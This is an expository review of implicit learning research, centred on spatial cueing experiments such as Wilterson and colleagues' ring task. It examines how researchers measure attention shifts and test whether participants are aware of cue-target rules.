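# Learning Cue-Target Rules Without Awareness, and Changing Behaviour Without Being Able to Report Why

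## Learning a rule without being able to state it

Implicit learning is learning that changes what people do even though they cannot say what they have learned. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, using invented grammars, repeating sequences of key presses and photographs of strangers. Some of this research is on how learning changes attention. Participants come to favour the place where something is likely to appear, respond faster when it appears there, and afterwards report having noticed no pattern.

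Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues (2020) used a task of this kind in *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness*. The participant looks at a dot in the middle of a grey screen. A red ring flashes for 35 milliseconds at one of ten places around the dot, and then a grid of black rings replaces it. Half a second after the red ring first appears, a thin white line appears inside one of the black rings, tilted slightly left or right, and the participant presses one of two keys to report the tilt. For any one participant, the line appears one grid position to the same side of the red ring's location (say the right) on 70% of trials, one position to the other side on 15%, and at the red ring's location on 15%. In the version most relevant here, the experimenters don't tell participants about this pattern.

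The ring is the *cue*, a stimulus that appears shortly before the target and may predict something about it. The line is the *target*, the stimulus the participant must respond to. The 70/15/15 split is the *cue-target rule*, which many papers call the contingency. The rule is statistical, so a single trial can neither confirm nor refute it. It can help participants attend to the right place in time for the target, but it can't help them choose the right key, because it has no bearing on the tilt of the line.

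Experimenters can't observe attention directly, so they infer it from reaction time, the interval between the target's onset and the key press. People respond sooner to something at a place they are already attending to. The ring task involves two kinds of attention. *Exogenous attention* is drawn automatically by a stimulus, such as a sudden flash. If it acted alone, responses would be fastest when the line appeared at the ring's position, and equally fast on the two sides. *Endogenous attention* is directed from within. If it acted alone, responses would be fastest on the likely side, and equally fast at the other two positions. Wilterson and colleagues found a mixture, so they separated the two by subtraction. The exogenous effect is the average reaction time at the side positions minus the average at the ring's position. The endogenous effect is the average on the unlikely side minus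 the average on the likely side. Both sides are equally far from the ring, so the ring's effect cancels out. Among 25 participants who had not been told about the rule, the endogenous effect was about ten milliseconds.

Wilterson and colleagues use "endogenous" for any internal control of attention, deliberate or not. Some researchers would object, because they reserve the word for attention that a person directs on purpose. The wider usage seems better for this subject, because the narrow one rules out by definition any endogenous shift that the person doesn't know about.

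After the last trial, the experimenters asked participants whether they had seen the red ring and whether they had noticed any pattern or relationship between it and the line. Most said, correctly, that the line tended to appear near the ring. None said that the line appeared more often on one side. A few proposed patterns that did not exist, such as the line sometimes appearing above or below the ring.

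### What the participant does not know

The participants described as learning "without awareness" might have been unaware of any of at least three things, and the experiments do not all concern the same one.

In the experiment described above, the ring was red and participants saw it, so they were aware of the cue. Experimenters can prevent people from seeing a cue by masking it. In a later variant, Wilterson and colleagues made the ring black, so that it disappeared into the black grid and participants did not realise there had been a cue.

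Participants might instead have seen the cue clearly but been unaware of the rule. Awareness of the rule comes in degrees. One person has a vague sense that the display is not random, another realises that the ring has some connection with the line, and a third could name the side. A questionnaire that counts only the third person as aware will class many participants as unaware.

Participants might also have been unaware that their own attention had shifted. This is different from being unaware of the rule, and a person can be aware of one without the other. *Nonconscious Acquisition of Information* (Lewicki, Hill and Czyzewska, 1992) describes a study whose participants were all faculty in a psychology department. They searched for a target on a screen and grew faster because its locations followed a hidden regularity. When the experimenters changed the regularity, performance dropped.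 The professors noticed the drop, knew that the study concerned nonconscious cognition, and tried hard to work out what was happening, but they blamed other causes, such as threatening subliminal images on the screen. They had noticed a change in their own performance without knowing the rule that explained it. Lewicki and colleagues also report the reverse kind of unawareness, in people who began to see a certain trait in strangers with a certain facial feature but remained convinced that the two were unrelated.

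The two questions in the ring experiment were about the cue and the rule. Nobody asked participants whether they had felt drawn to one side of the ring, so the experiment doesn't show whether they had any sense of the shift itself.

Even a correct answer to that question would not by itself show introspective access. If the experimenter tells a participant that the line usually appears on the right, the participant might say "I suppose I attend more to the right". This may be true, but an onlooker who knew the rule could have said the same. *Introspective access* is the ability to report an inner state or disposition on the basis of that state itself. A *self-model* is information inside a system that describes the system's own states or dispositions and that the system uses. Neither implies the other. A brain could use a description of its own attention that the person cannot report, which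 is roughly what the theory behind the ring experiment proposes. The absence of a report therefore does not settle whether the change belongs to a self-model.

### The inference, and its weak premise

Most of the field relies on one piece of reasoning, which can be put like this:

1. Participants perform better when the target follows the rule than when it does not, so they have learned the rule.
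2. The same participants, when asked, show no knowledge of the rule.
3. Therefore they have knowledge that guides their behaviour and lies outside their introspective access.

Shanks, Malejka and Vadillo (2021), in *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes*, estimate that many hundreds of studies use this general design, which has one measure of performance and one of awareness. The serious dispute is over premise 2.

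Premise 1 rests on a positive finding. Some well-known effects in this literature have disappeared when the experiments were repeated, but a researcher who doubts an effect can test more people on more trials, which will make a real difference stand out more clearly. Premise 2 depends on a failure to find awareness. As Shanks and colleagues point out, the data support a conclusion about unconscious processes only if one is willing to assert that awareness is zero, meaning that the null hypothesis is true. A non-significant result on an awareness test does not establish this, because a short and noisy test can easily miss awareness that is there.

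Suppose 25 people each answer four two-choice questions about the rule, and know just enough to be right 55% of the time instead of 50%. If the answers are independent, a standard one-sided test at the 5% level requires at least 59 correct answers out of 100 to show that the group did better than guessing. The group will fall short about three times in four, and the experimenter may then wrongly conclude that participants were unaware. The same mistake can happen in real studies. Shanks and colleagues discuss a brain-imaging experiment on masked words in which participants' judgements on "invisible" trials were close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was around 70%.

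Researchers have less incentive to measure awareness carefully than to measure performance carefully. Noise in a performance measure usually hides the effect they are looking for, but noise in an awareness test helps their case by hiding awareness that would undermine their conclusion. According to Shanks and colleagues, when researchers have used larger samples or pooled their data, awareness has commonly turned out to be above chance. On the rival account, a single body of weak but conscious knowledge both speeds up responses and informs answers on the awareness test, which is too insensitive to detect it. Someone with a faint hunch about the right-hand side could respond ten milliseconds faster because of it and still say "no" when asked about patterns.

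In *The neural basis of implicit learning and memory*, Paul Reber (2013), who accepts that implicit learning occurs, traces much of the controversy about it to its definition. Researchers identify implicit learning by the absence of something (conscious awareness, or dependence on the brain's medial temporal lobe), and an absence can't be proved. Reber proposes looking instead for a positive account based on the brain's general capacity to adjust its circuits with experience. Such an account may well be right about how the learning works, but an experimenter can't use it to tell whether a participant knew the rule.

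Premise 2 has another weakness, which more data would not fix. The question has to be about what the participant learned. If people improve by learning something simpler than the rule the experimenter had in mind, they will fail to state that rule, but this will be very weak evidence that they learned without awareness. The earliest experiments in the field had this problem.

### Grammars, sequences and faces

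The term "implicit learning" first appeared in print in 1967, in a paper on artificial grammars by Arthur Reber (not the Paul Reber above). *Implicit Learning*, by Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues, recounts that Arthur Reber wanted a laboratory analogue of language learning. In the standard task, participants try to memorise strings of letters generated by a finite-state grammar, which is a small set of states with permitted moves between them, each move adding a letter. They then sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. Participants became sensitive to the grammar's structure, seemingly without being aware of it, and for some two decades many psychologists took this to mean that the mind abstracts rules unconsciously.

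Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, proposed that participants could reject a new string without grasping the grammar, by remembering which pairs of neighbouring letters occurred in the training strings and noticing an unfamiliar pair. They tested this with ungrammatical strings made entirely of legitimate pairs in the wrong places. Participants were extremely poor at identifying these strings as ungrammatical, though still better than chance. In another experiment, the letter pairs that participants could consciously recognise were enough to account for their performance on the usual test. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, likewise found that participants' judgements of isolated parts of strings could account for how they classified whole ones. These results suggest that participants may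 never have learned the grammar, and that they were at least partly aware of what they did learn.

Nissen and Bullemer's 1987 sequence task used positions on a screen instead of letters. Schwarb and Schumacher describe the procedure in *Generalized lessons about sequence learning* (2012). An asterisk appeared at one of four places and the participant pressed the matching button. For one group the positions followed a repeating sequence of ten, and for the other they were random. The sequence group became faster and more accurate, but 11 of its 12 members said when asked that they had noticed a sequence, so this result is not evidence of learning without awareness. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely impairs memory, did learn the sequence without noticing it. They were slower overall than healthy participants but sped up along the same curve, as the review *Procedural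 Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* (2015) notes.

The patients are striking but slightly unreliable evidence, because a person with amnesia who reports no sequence may have noticed one an hour earlier and forgotten it. People can also notice that there is a sequence without knowing what it is. Frensch and Miner (1994) point to tests in which participants had to recall the sequence or predict its next item. The results indicated that people who had learned the sequence were not necessarily aware of what it was. Later researchers also questioned what the speed-up measured, since some positions came up more often than others in the original sequence and participants could get faster by learning that alone. By 1994 Reed and Johnson had therefore introduced sequences in which each position depends on the previous two and the simple frequencies are balanced, and people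 learned those too.

Pawel Lewicki's studies of the 1980s used the most lifelike material and have since been the most seriously challenged. In the best known, participants looked at photographs of women while hearing descriptions of their characters. Personality was paired with hair length, so that the long-haired women were kind, for example, and the short-haired ones capable. Participants later judged new faces, and Lewicki reported that they took *longer* to answer when the question matched the hidden pairing. He reasoned that they now had something relevant in memory to search through. *Implicit Covariation Learning* (Hendrickx and De Houwer, 1997) summarises a series of exact and looser replications, run under tight experimental control, that found little evidence for the effect. Lewicki's group replied that it appears only when people take in the material as a whole and do not analyse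 it.

A decade later Barker and Andrade (2007), in *Hidden co-variation detection produces faster, not slower, social judgements*, repeated the hair-length study with better-matched photographs and 32 students. The students answered questions that fitted the pairing about 225 milliseconds faster (standard error 105), whereas the original study had found slower answers. When asked what they had based their answers on, they mentioned the women's eyes or smiles. Barker and Andrade see the result as confirming that people detect such pairings, and faster responses do agree better with the rest of the literature. But it seems generous to count the result as a replication, since the effect was reversed and each person answered only eight test questions.

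The stronger evidence from Lewicki's laboratory comes from the target-location experiments, the kind that the professors took part in. In one of these, the experimenters offered students $100 and unlimited time to find the pattern they had apparently learned. Some spent many hours on it, and none came close. This rules out the suspicion that participants just can't be bothered to answer. It is a weaker answer to the objection about letter pairs, because some of the patterns in this series depended on four variables at once, and a student could have learned a useful fragment without being able to state the whole.

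Lambert and Sumich (1996), in *Spatial orienting controlled without awareness*, studied this question in spatial attention, using a task similar to the ring and the line. Participants had only to detect a dot. A word appeared to the left or right of centre 600 milliseconds before the dot, and participants were told to ignore it. Whether the word named a living or a non-living thing predicted where the dot would appear. The words influenced attention, but a questionnaire at the end gave no sign that participants had noticed the connection. The cue was visible and the rule can be stated in one sentence, so there is much less doubt about what there was to learn.

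Even simple designs can leave some doubt about what participants learned and whether they were aware of it. In *Side-specific implicit training of attentional disengagement and reorienting* (2025), cues on the left of the screen predicted targets on the right, while cues on the right were uninformative. Targets therefore appeared slightly more often on the right overall, and participants might have learned only that. The researchers used the uninformative cues to argue that participants had learned the rule itself. To assess awareness, they relied on a debriefing questionnaire, which "gave us no reason to assume" that anyone had noticed the rule. They also found the same learning among participants who had guessed the opposite rule or thought the cues uninformative, and concluded that the effect was "most likely" implicit.

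## Reaction-time experiments in which attention follows a rule nobody reports

A session of the ring task lasts about ten minutes. The participant sits 30 centimetres from the screen with their head on a chinrest. The red ring flashes 1.2 seconds after the central dot appears, and the tilted line that follows it is visible for 80 milliseconds. The participant has one second from the line's onset to respond. Anyone who misses the deadline sees a "too slow" warning and gets an extra trial of the same kind. Wilterson and colleagues gave each person 200 trials. Under the 70/15/15 split, the line appeared on the likely side of the ring in 140 trials, on the unlikely side in 30 and at the ring's own position in 30. The likely side was the right for some participants and the left for others.

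The grid is a mask, a pattern shown so soon after another stimulus that it can stop people from seeing that stimulus. Here it hides only a black ring, but Wilterson and colleagues kept it in every version so that the results would be comparable. They chose the half-second between ring and line after pilot studies. At half a second they could still measure both the automatic pull of a flash, which tends to peak early, and endogenous attention, which lasts longer.

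Most experiments of this type use two cue positions, one on each side of the screen. Wilterson and colleagues used ten, because people in their pilot studies who saw many positions did not discover the rule on their own. Each ring position comes up about 20 times in a session, and the line follows on the likely side about 14 of those times. A participant who thinks in terms of places on the screen sees lines appearing all over the grid. To find the rule, they would have to think of each trial as a step from ring to line, ignore where the step began, and keep a rough count of the steps in each direction, while judging tilts under time pressure. The exceptions make this harder, because someone who correctly guesses "one to the right" has only about a one-in-six chance (0.7 to the fifth power) of seeing the guess hold for the next five trials.

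### Two difference scores

Written as formulas, with RT for reaction time and only correct key presses counted, the two subtractions are:

*Endogenous effect* = mean RT on the unlikely side − mean RT on the likely side

*Exogenous effect* = (sum of all RTs on both sides ÷ number of those trials) − mean RT at the ring's position

A hypothetical participant averages 480 milliseconds over the 140 likely-side trials, 490 over the 30 unlikely-side trials and 472 over the 30 trials at the ring's position. The endogenous effect is 490 − 480 = 10 milliseconds. The average over both sides is (140 × 480 + 30 × 490) ÷ 170, or about 481.8, so the exogenous effect is about 481.8 − 472 = 9.8 milliseconds. A simple average of 480 and 490 would weight the 30 unlikely trials as heavily as the 140 likely ones, giving 485 and an exogenous effect of 13 milliseconds.

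The exogenous score partly depends on the endogenous one, because a learned shift to one side makes the ring's pull look weaker than it is. Someone who feels no pull towards the ring, and who averages 480 milliseconds on the likely side and 490 at both of the other positions, would have an exogenous score of about −8 milliseconds, as if the ring had repelled their attention. The endogenous score, which is the one that matters for the question of implicit learning, doesn't have this problem.

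### An effect of about ten milliseconds

In experiment 1, Wilterson and colleagues explained the rule beforehand and told participants which side was more likely. In experiment 2, they mentioned neither the rule nor the purpose of the ring. In experiment 5, they again did not mention the rule, but they used 22 ring positions and a stronger regularity, with the line appearing on the likely side in 85% of trials, on the unlikely side in 15%, and never at the ring's position.

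| Experiment | Told the rule? | People analysed | Ring positions | Trials each | Endogenous effect (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 28 | 10 | 200 | 8.91 ms (2.49) |
| 2 | No | 25 | 10 | 200 | 10.43 ms (4.33) |
| 5 | No | 30 | 22 | 384 | 9.50 ms (2.57) |

All three effects differ reliably from zero, although the evidence is weakest in experiment 2 (p = 0.024, against 0.001 or less in the others). The effects are small in absolute terms, which Wilterson and colleagues had expected because the positions they compared were only 3.5 degrees of visual angle apart. Tasks that compare widely separated positions can produce differences of up to 50 milliseconds.

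Wilterson and colleagues excluded one of the 29 people in Experiment 1, whose reaction times were far out of line with the rest, and nine of the 34 in Experiment 2. Of those nine, two got fewer than 80% of the tilts right, and seven said afterwards that they had had trouble seeing the ring consistently. The researchers suggest that people who don't know the ring matters tend to ignore it. Dropping a fifth of a sample because of what people say afterwards can distort a result, but here it probably works against the claim of unawareness, because the people who remained had seen the ring reliably and so had the best chance of noticing what it predicted. Experiment 5 excluded seven of its 37 people because the eye tracker failed for four, two could not see the ring clearly or consistently, and one was an outlier in reaction time.

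The score describes the group much better than it describes any one person. The standard error in experiment 2 implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 22 milliseconds, twice the size of the average effect. If the scores followed a bell curve, about three participants in ten scored below zero. Much of this spread is probably noise, since each person contributed at most 30 trials on the unlikely side. But with this much spread, the average could come from 25 people who each gained ten milliseconds, or from five who gained fifty and twenty who gained nothing. A few participants who had worked out the rule without saying so could, in principle, have produced the whole effect.

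### Eye movements and a favourite side of the screen

A participant could respond faster on the right without shifting attention, just by looking further to the right, because lines are easier to judge near the centre of gaze, where vision is sharpest. In experiment 5, Wilterson and colleagues therefore tracked participants' eyes. They first removed every trial with a blink or a rapid eye movement, about 13% of trials. The endogenous effect in the remaining trials was 9.60 milliseconds, practically unchanged. They then looked for a steady offset in gaze by comparing the average gaze position of people trained on a rightward rule with that of people trained on a leftward one. The difference was 0.06 degrees, with a standard error of 0.27, and was opposite to the direction that would explain the effect. So the effect came from covert attention, which moves while the eyes stay still.

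The other worry is that participants had learned something simpler than the rule. If the line usually appears to the right of the ring, a person might learn to favour the right half of the screen and ignore the ring. People can learn such preferences. In a search task in *Guidance of attention by statistical learning when multiple guidance mechanisms compete*, 38 participants found the target about 300 milliseconds sooner when it was in the quadrant of the screen where it appeared most often. The 28 who failed to identify that quadrant in a four-way choice also showed the preference.

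Wilterson and colleagues used the layout of the grid to tell the two kinds of learning apart. Lines could appear in seven columns. A line in one of the middle three columns might have followed a ring on its left or right, so the same place was sometimes on the likely side of the ring and sometimes on the unlikely side. Participants responded 8.36 milliseconds faster (standard error 3.44) when the line was on the likely side. A preference for one half of the screen can't produce this difference, because the place is the same in both cases. Wilterson and colleagues also compared the columns just left and just right of centre, regardless of where the ring had been. Participants were 2.56 milliseconds slower (standard error 3.33) on the side that a preference for one half of the screen should have favoured, which is indistinguishable from no preference.

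These checks make experiment 5 the best evidence of the three that participants' attention followed the ring, but it is poorer evidence that they were unaware of the rule. Wilterson and colleagues state that participants lacked explicit knowledge of the rule, but they report no questionnaire answers about it for this experiment. Participants must have said something about the ring, since two were dropped for not seeing it properly. We can't assume that the results of experiment 2 apply here, because participants had almost twice as many trials in which to guess the rule, and a correct guess about a rule that holds on 85% of trials has a better than two-in-five chance of holding for five trials in a row. The larger number of ring positions may have offset this, but only participants' answers could confirm that it did.

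### A rule, a familiar pairing, or the last trial

Even if attention followed the ring, participants may not have learned the rule "one to the right of the ring". They could have learned which pairs of positions go together. In experiment 2, for a given ring position, the line appeared about 14 times at the neighbouring place on the likely side and three times at the one on the other side. Risko, Blais and colleagues (2008), in *Covert orienting*, propose a similar explanation for the well-known finding that a cue has a larger effect when it is correct more often. They suggest that people respond faster to combinations of cue and target that they have met more often, which requires no strategic use of attention. Researchers usually take the finding to mean that people strategically give more attention to a more useful cue. Someone who had learned ten separate pairings might truthfully say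 that they noticed no overall pattern. Wilterson and colleagues addressed a version of this problem in their sixth experiment by testing ring positions on which participants had not been trained.

A still simpler possibility is that participants were influenced by the trial they had just done. *Sequence effects in a spatial cueing task* (2007) found that people gained more from a correct cue, and lost more from a misleading one, if the previous cue had been correct. Suppose that, similarly, people respond a little faster when the line is on the same side of the ring as it was last time. In experiment 2, a likely-side trial follows another likely-side trial 70% of the time, while an unlikely-side trial follows another unlikely-side trial only 15% of the time. With that difference of 55 percentage points, a carry-over of 18 milliseconds from one trial to the next would produce an endogenous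 effect of 10 milliseconds. Participants who said they noticed nothing would then have had no lasting knowledge of a rule to report, conscious or otherwise.

*Side-specific implicit training of attentional disengagement and reorienting* provides good evidence against this last explanation, at least for its own task. The researchers, a group in Munich, were looking for a treatment for spatial neglect, a condition in which people with damage to one side of the brain, usually the right, fail to attend to the opposite side of space. Many of these patients struggle to shift their attention away from something on their unaffected side. Patients often don't realise that anything is wrong, so a training method that requires no insight would be useful. The researchers first tested their method on 36 healthy people.

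Participants looked at a cross surrounded by four boxes. As a cue, the outline of one box thickened for 299 milliseconds. After an equally long pause, an X or an O appeared, either in that box or in the one horizontally opposite, and participants pressed a button to identify the letter. For the first 80 trials, the cue did not predict where the letter would appear. For the next 240, the letter appeared on the opposite side after 80% of left-hand cues, while right-hand cues remained uninformative. In the final 160 trials, no cue was informative. The experimenters announced none of these changes, and the breaks did not coincide with them.

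To measure learning, the researchers compared the delay in moving attention away from left-hand and right-hand cues. For each side, they calculated this delay by subtracting the reaction time when the letter appeared in the cued box from the reaction time when it appeared in the opposite box. They then subtracted the right-hand delay from the left-hand delay, so a negative result means that participants move attention away from the left more easily than from the right. Since both delays come from the same people at the same stage of the experiment, general improvement with practice cancels out.

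Before training, the difference was 4 milliseconds. In the three thirds of the training, it was −31, −17 and −20. Oddly, the difference was largest in the first third, by the end of which participants had encountered only 32 left-hand cues followed by a letter on the right. The researchers say this could be chance or a sign that people learn such rules quickly. After training, when the cues no longer predicted anything, the difference was −18 over the first 80 trials and −14 over the next 80.

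The asymmetry lasted for at least 160 trials in this last phase, even though letters now appeared equally often on either side after a left-hand cue. If participants had only been repeating what worked on the previous trial, the asymmetry should have vanished almost immediately, so something more durable must have built up during the training. A memory for familiar pairings would also last, so this result does not rule out the account of Risko and colleagues.

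The long uninformative phases make the participants' reports harder to interpret. The questionnaire asked about cues in general across the whole experiment. Across all 480 trials, with left and right cues combined, the target appeared opposite the cue about 57% of the time. A participant who answered "about half" was therefore nearly right, but might still have noticed during the middle phase that left-hand cues were different.

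### A cue that slowed people down

In all of these experiments, learning the rule made people faster where speed was useful. *Disadvantageous associations* (Nico and Daprati, 2015) describes a cue that sometimes made participants slower and that they did not report understanding. The three experiments had 16 participants each. A coloured heart, spade or club appeared for 150 milliseconds in a central box. Roughly half a second later, a second shape appeared in a box to the left or right, and participants answered a question about it, such as whether it was a club. The colour of the first shape could predict the location of the second. For example, blue might always mean left and red always right, while green meant that either side was possible. Participants did 1,152 trials, half of them with an informative colour.

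In the first experiment, participants took 523 milliseconds to respond after an informative colour and 492 after an uninformative one. In the second, the cue was the pitch of a tone instead of a colour, and the gap widened, with responses taking 602 milliseconds after an informative tone and 508 after an uninformative one. In the third, colour was again the cue, but the same neutral beep accompanied the first shape on every trial. This time participants responded much faster after an informative colour, taking 366 milliseconds against 496. In a short interview afterwards, no participant in any of the experiments described what the cue predicted. Some in the first experiment thought the colours changed to make the task less boring.

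The shape of the first stimulus could match or conflict with the answer that the second one required, and participants had to stop themselves from responding to it. Nico and Daprati suggest that this effort made participants process the location information too late to use it, which slowed them down. They also suggest that the beep made the first stimulus stand out more, so that participants took in its colour early enough to benefit. This explanation is possible, but Nico and Daprati did not measure the effort or the timing directly.

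People may respond more slowly after a less common colour or tone, and this could explain the slowing without any learning. The colour cue was never wrong, so Nico and Daprati had no trials on which it misled people and had to compare informative colours with an uninformative one. The two informative colours shared half of the trials, so each appeared about half as often as the uninformative colour. This explanation would also fit with the slowing being equally large in all six blocks of the first two experiments. An effect of learning ought to start near zero and grow, unless participants finished learning within the first block of 192 trials. The ring task avoids this problem because the same red ring precedes lines on both sides.

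Rarity can't explain the advantage in the third experiment, which grew from 11 milliseconds in the first block to 113 in the second and 187 in the sixth. Participants clearly learned something, but they may have been aware of it. Nico and Daprati had cited the constant size of the effect in the first experiment as objective support for the view that participants were not gradually working out the cue's role. By the same standard, the steep growth in the third experiment suggests that some participants did work it out. A perfectly reliable colour code is also much easier to spot than a 70% rule spread over ten positions, and participants had about an hour to spot it.

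Lewicki's hair-length effect was also a slowing that turned into a speed-up when others repeated the study. If a researcher would accept a difference in either direction as evidence of learning, chance and irrelevant features of the stimuli have twice as many ways to look like learning. Nico and Daprati say that the slowing in their study was unexpected, but Wilterson and colleagues had specified before testing that responses should be faster on the likely side.

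### People who know the rule

All 28 participants in experiment 1 knew the rule, and all of them said afterwards that they had observed it at work. Yet their endogenous effect was, if anything, slightly smaller than that of the uninformed participants in experiment 2. The data are too imprecise to show that knowing the rule makes no difference. The gap between the two groups is 1.5 milliseconds, and their standard errors imply an uncertainty of about ten milliseconds either way. Telling people the rule could have nearly doubled the effect, or more than halved it, and we could not tell from this comparison. Wilterson and colleagues also did not design the experiments for this comparison. They tested the groups in separate experiments, and only the uninformed group lost people who had trouble seeing the ring.

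Other experiments, however, found similar results. Bartolomeo, Decaix and Siéroff (2007), in *The phenomenology of endogenous orienting*, gave people cueing tasks without telling them how often the cue was correct. About half could describe the relationship afterwards. The other half could not, but their attention still followed the rule when the cue was peripheral (off to the side, like the red ring). In a further experiment, explicit instructions brought no dramatic improvement. *Neural correlates of primary and reflective consciousness of spatial orienting* describes a similar task in which the cues became 80% predictive without warning, and again half of the participants could report this afterwards. These proportions suggest that Wilterson and colleagues were wise to use many ring positions, because far fewer participants might have remained unaware of the rule with a simpler layout.

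Bartolomeo and colleagues also found that when the cue was a symbol at the centre of the screen, only people who could describe the relationship showed a reliable effect. Nico and Daprati's coloured shapes were also central symbols, which is another reason to be cautious about the large unaware benefit in their third experiment. *The relation between implicit statistical learning and proactivity as revealed by EEG* likewise found that participants who were unaware of the contingency did not speed up on predictable targets. Informative cues therefore do not always produce learning without a report, and the evidence for such learning is best for cues that draw attention to a place near the target or opposite it.

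Informed and uninformed people had similar scores, which limits what reaction times can reveal about knowledge. Informed participants may know the rule but not use it, their attention being guided by the same gradual learning as everyone else's, or they may shift their attention on purpose and gain about as much. The endogenous score is the same in both cases. It shows that the relation between ring and line affected how fast people responded, which is good evidence that their attention had come to follow that relation. But a participant in experiment 2 who had worked out the rule without saying so could have produced the same ten-millisecond score as one who had no idea, and only their answers to questions could tell the two apart.

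## What people are asked: open questions, forced choices and confidence

Timmermans and Cleeremans (2015), in *How can we measure awareness?*, call a test of awareness *exhaustive* if it detects everything a participant consciously knows about the rule, and *exclusive* if only conscious knowledge affects the result. An ideal test would be both, but they doubt that any test can be. Researchers will class some people who consciously know the rule as unaware if their test is not exhaustive, and some unaware people as aware if it is not exclusive.

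Researchers use at least eight kinds of test. The table gives an example question for each kind, to be put to someone who has just finished the ring task.

| Test | Sample question | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended report | Was there any pattern in what you saw? | Misses knowledge that people hold with little confidence |
| Prompted yes/no question | Was the line more often on one side of the ring? | People with a hunch can truthfully say no |
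| Forced choice | Which side was it, left or right? Guess if you must. | May count an unconscious influence on a guess as awareness |
| Generation task | Here is the ring. Where will the line appear? | A learned habit can produce the right answer |
| Recognition test | Does this ring and line look familiar? | Familiarity may itself come from implicit learning |
| Confidence rating | How sure are you of that answer? | People mean different things by "guess" |
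| Wagering | How much will you bet on that answer? | Cautious people bet little on what they know |
| Process dissociation | Point to where the line would usually *not* appear. | People may not act on knowledge they distrust |

### Open and prompted questions

An open question leaves participants to decide what is worth mentioning. The psychologist Charles Eriksen objected in the 1950s that someone who reports nothing may know something but not be confident enough in it to mention it. People may also leave out something they noticed because they don't realise it is relevant to the task.

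Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning: Below the subjective threshold*, describe two attempts to measure how much free report leaves out. In an artificial-grammar experiment by Mathews and colleagues, participants sorted letter strings and stopped after every ten to explain how to do it. Untrained people then sorted strings by following transcripts of these explanations. They did much better than chance but always worse than the people who had given the explanations. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry applied their participants' stated rules mechanically to the test strings. The rules gave the right answer 53% of the time, while the participants had scored 63%.

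People could do more than they could explain, but this doesn't show that the rest of their knowledge was unconscious. Describing a grammar means recalling many small facts, many of them uncertain, and Dienes and Berry note that people often recall more on a second try. The rule in the ring task is much easier to put into words, so the main worry there is that people may have faint hunches they don't report.

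Open questions can also make people look more aware than they are. In *Implicit Learning of True and False Belief Sequences*, 11 of 18 participants said yes when asked whether they had noticed anything particular, and 10 of them said it was a pattern. Yet these 11 were right only 49% of the time on a recognition test where guessing would give 50%. They may have noticed something irrelevant, or assumed from the question that the experimenter had hidden something.

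A prompted question is more specific. *Strong Conscious Cues Suppress Preferential Gaze Allocation to Unconscious Cues* first asked participants three questions about general biases, so as not to give away the link between colour and motion, and then asked directly whether they had noticed it. Anyone who said yes had to specify the link. Two of the 22 participants named it correctly and the other 20 said no. Asking for details helps identify people who say yes just to be agreeable, but not those who say no because they aren't sure.

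### The questions in the Princeton scanner study

Wilterson, Nastase and colleagues (2021), in *Attention, awareness, and the right temporoparietal junction*, ran 600 trials of the ring task in a brain scanner, with the line appearing on the likely side 85% of the time. Afterwards they asked much the same two questions as in the original experiment, one about seeing the ring and one about noticing any pattern. They then asked anyone who had not described the rule whether they had noticed that the line appeared more often to one side of the ring, and whether they knew which side. They recorded the answers as yes or no.

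Everyone had seen the ring. The answers about patterns resembled the earlier ones, except that one person had realised the line was more likely to be on one side. The researchers excluded that person from the analysis. The other 18 said they had not noticed this and did not know which side it might be, but as a group they had responded faster when the line was on the more likely side.

The order of the questions is sensible, because the specific question can't influence the answer to the general one. The last question is much better than an open one, since it tells people exactly what there was to notice. But it combines two questions, and a participant might have had different answers to them. More importantly, nobody had to guess, so someone who leaned slightly towards the right could honestly have said that they didn't know.

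Wilterson and colleagues give two reasons for not using forced choice, both about their second experiment, where the ring was black and participants were not supposed to see it. One is that they would have had to tell participants about the ring, which would have made them more likely to see it. That is a good reason not to ask about the cue during the task, but they could still have asked about the rule after the last trial, when the question could no longer affect what participants noticed during the task. The concern also doesn't apply to the first experiment, where the experimenters pointed out the red ring from the start.

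Their other reason is that objective measures do not necessarily capture subjective awareness. This applies to the rule as much as to the cue, because a participant could pick the correct side while feeling that they were only guessing. A forced choice therefore needs careful interpretation, but that doesn't justify leaving it out. The experimenters could have asked everyone to pick a side and say how sure they were, which would have taken a few seconds.

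A single forced choice would not have settled much unless a large majority had got it right. Suppose 25 people each guess the side once. If nobody knows anything, 17 or more will be right 5.4% of the time and 18 or more 2.2% of the time, so a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 18 correct answers. Now suppose each person has a 30% chance of knowing the side, and those who don't know it toss a coin. On average, 65% will answer correctly (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5), but the group will reach 18 only about 31% of the time. In the remaining experiments, the researchers would find no significant evidence of awareness, although seven or eight people typically knew the side.

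With the scanner study's 18 participants, the threshold would be 13 and the chance of reaching it about 35%. An experimenter would need about 70 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this much knowledge. Asking each person the same question several times wouldn't help, because they would presumably give the same answer each time.

### Four criteria for a fair test

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, list four criteria that a test of awareness should meet: reliability, relevance, immediacy and sensitivity. They argue that many studies presented as evidence of unconscious influences do not meet these criteria.

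*Reliability*, in their sense, means that answers should not depend on anything that doesn't affect the behaviour being explained, such as a wish to please the experimenter. In the ring task, embarrassment at having missed something obvious could change what a participant says without changing how fast they press a key.

*Relevance*, which the early grammar experiments lacked, means that the question should be about the information people actually used. Shanks and St. John called this requirement the information criterion in 1994. Newell and Shanks illustrate it with an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, in which people chose the best of several pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but said they had chosen it for its quality and denied that position had played any part. Newell and Shanks suggest that people inspected the pairs from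 left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. Someone who did this would end up with the last pair and would be right to say that they were judging quality. To show an unconscious influence, the experimenters would have had to ask about this procedure and find that people denied using it. In the ring task, a question about sides could fail in the same way if participants had learned separate pairings of positions.

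*Immediacy* means asking during the task, or as soon as possible after it, before people forget. A participant in the scanner had about an hour to form a suspicion and drop it. But asking during the task can teach people the rule. *Being in the Know* therefore repeated an experiment with the awareness questions moved to the very end, and again found that people learned more about salient cues than about inconspicuous ones. Only participants who answered all four awareness questions correctly showed this difference, so here, at least, the late questions still detected relevant knowledge.

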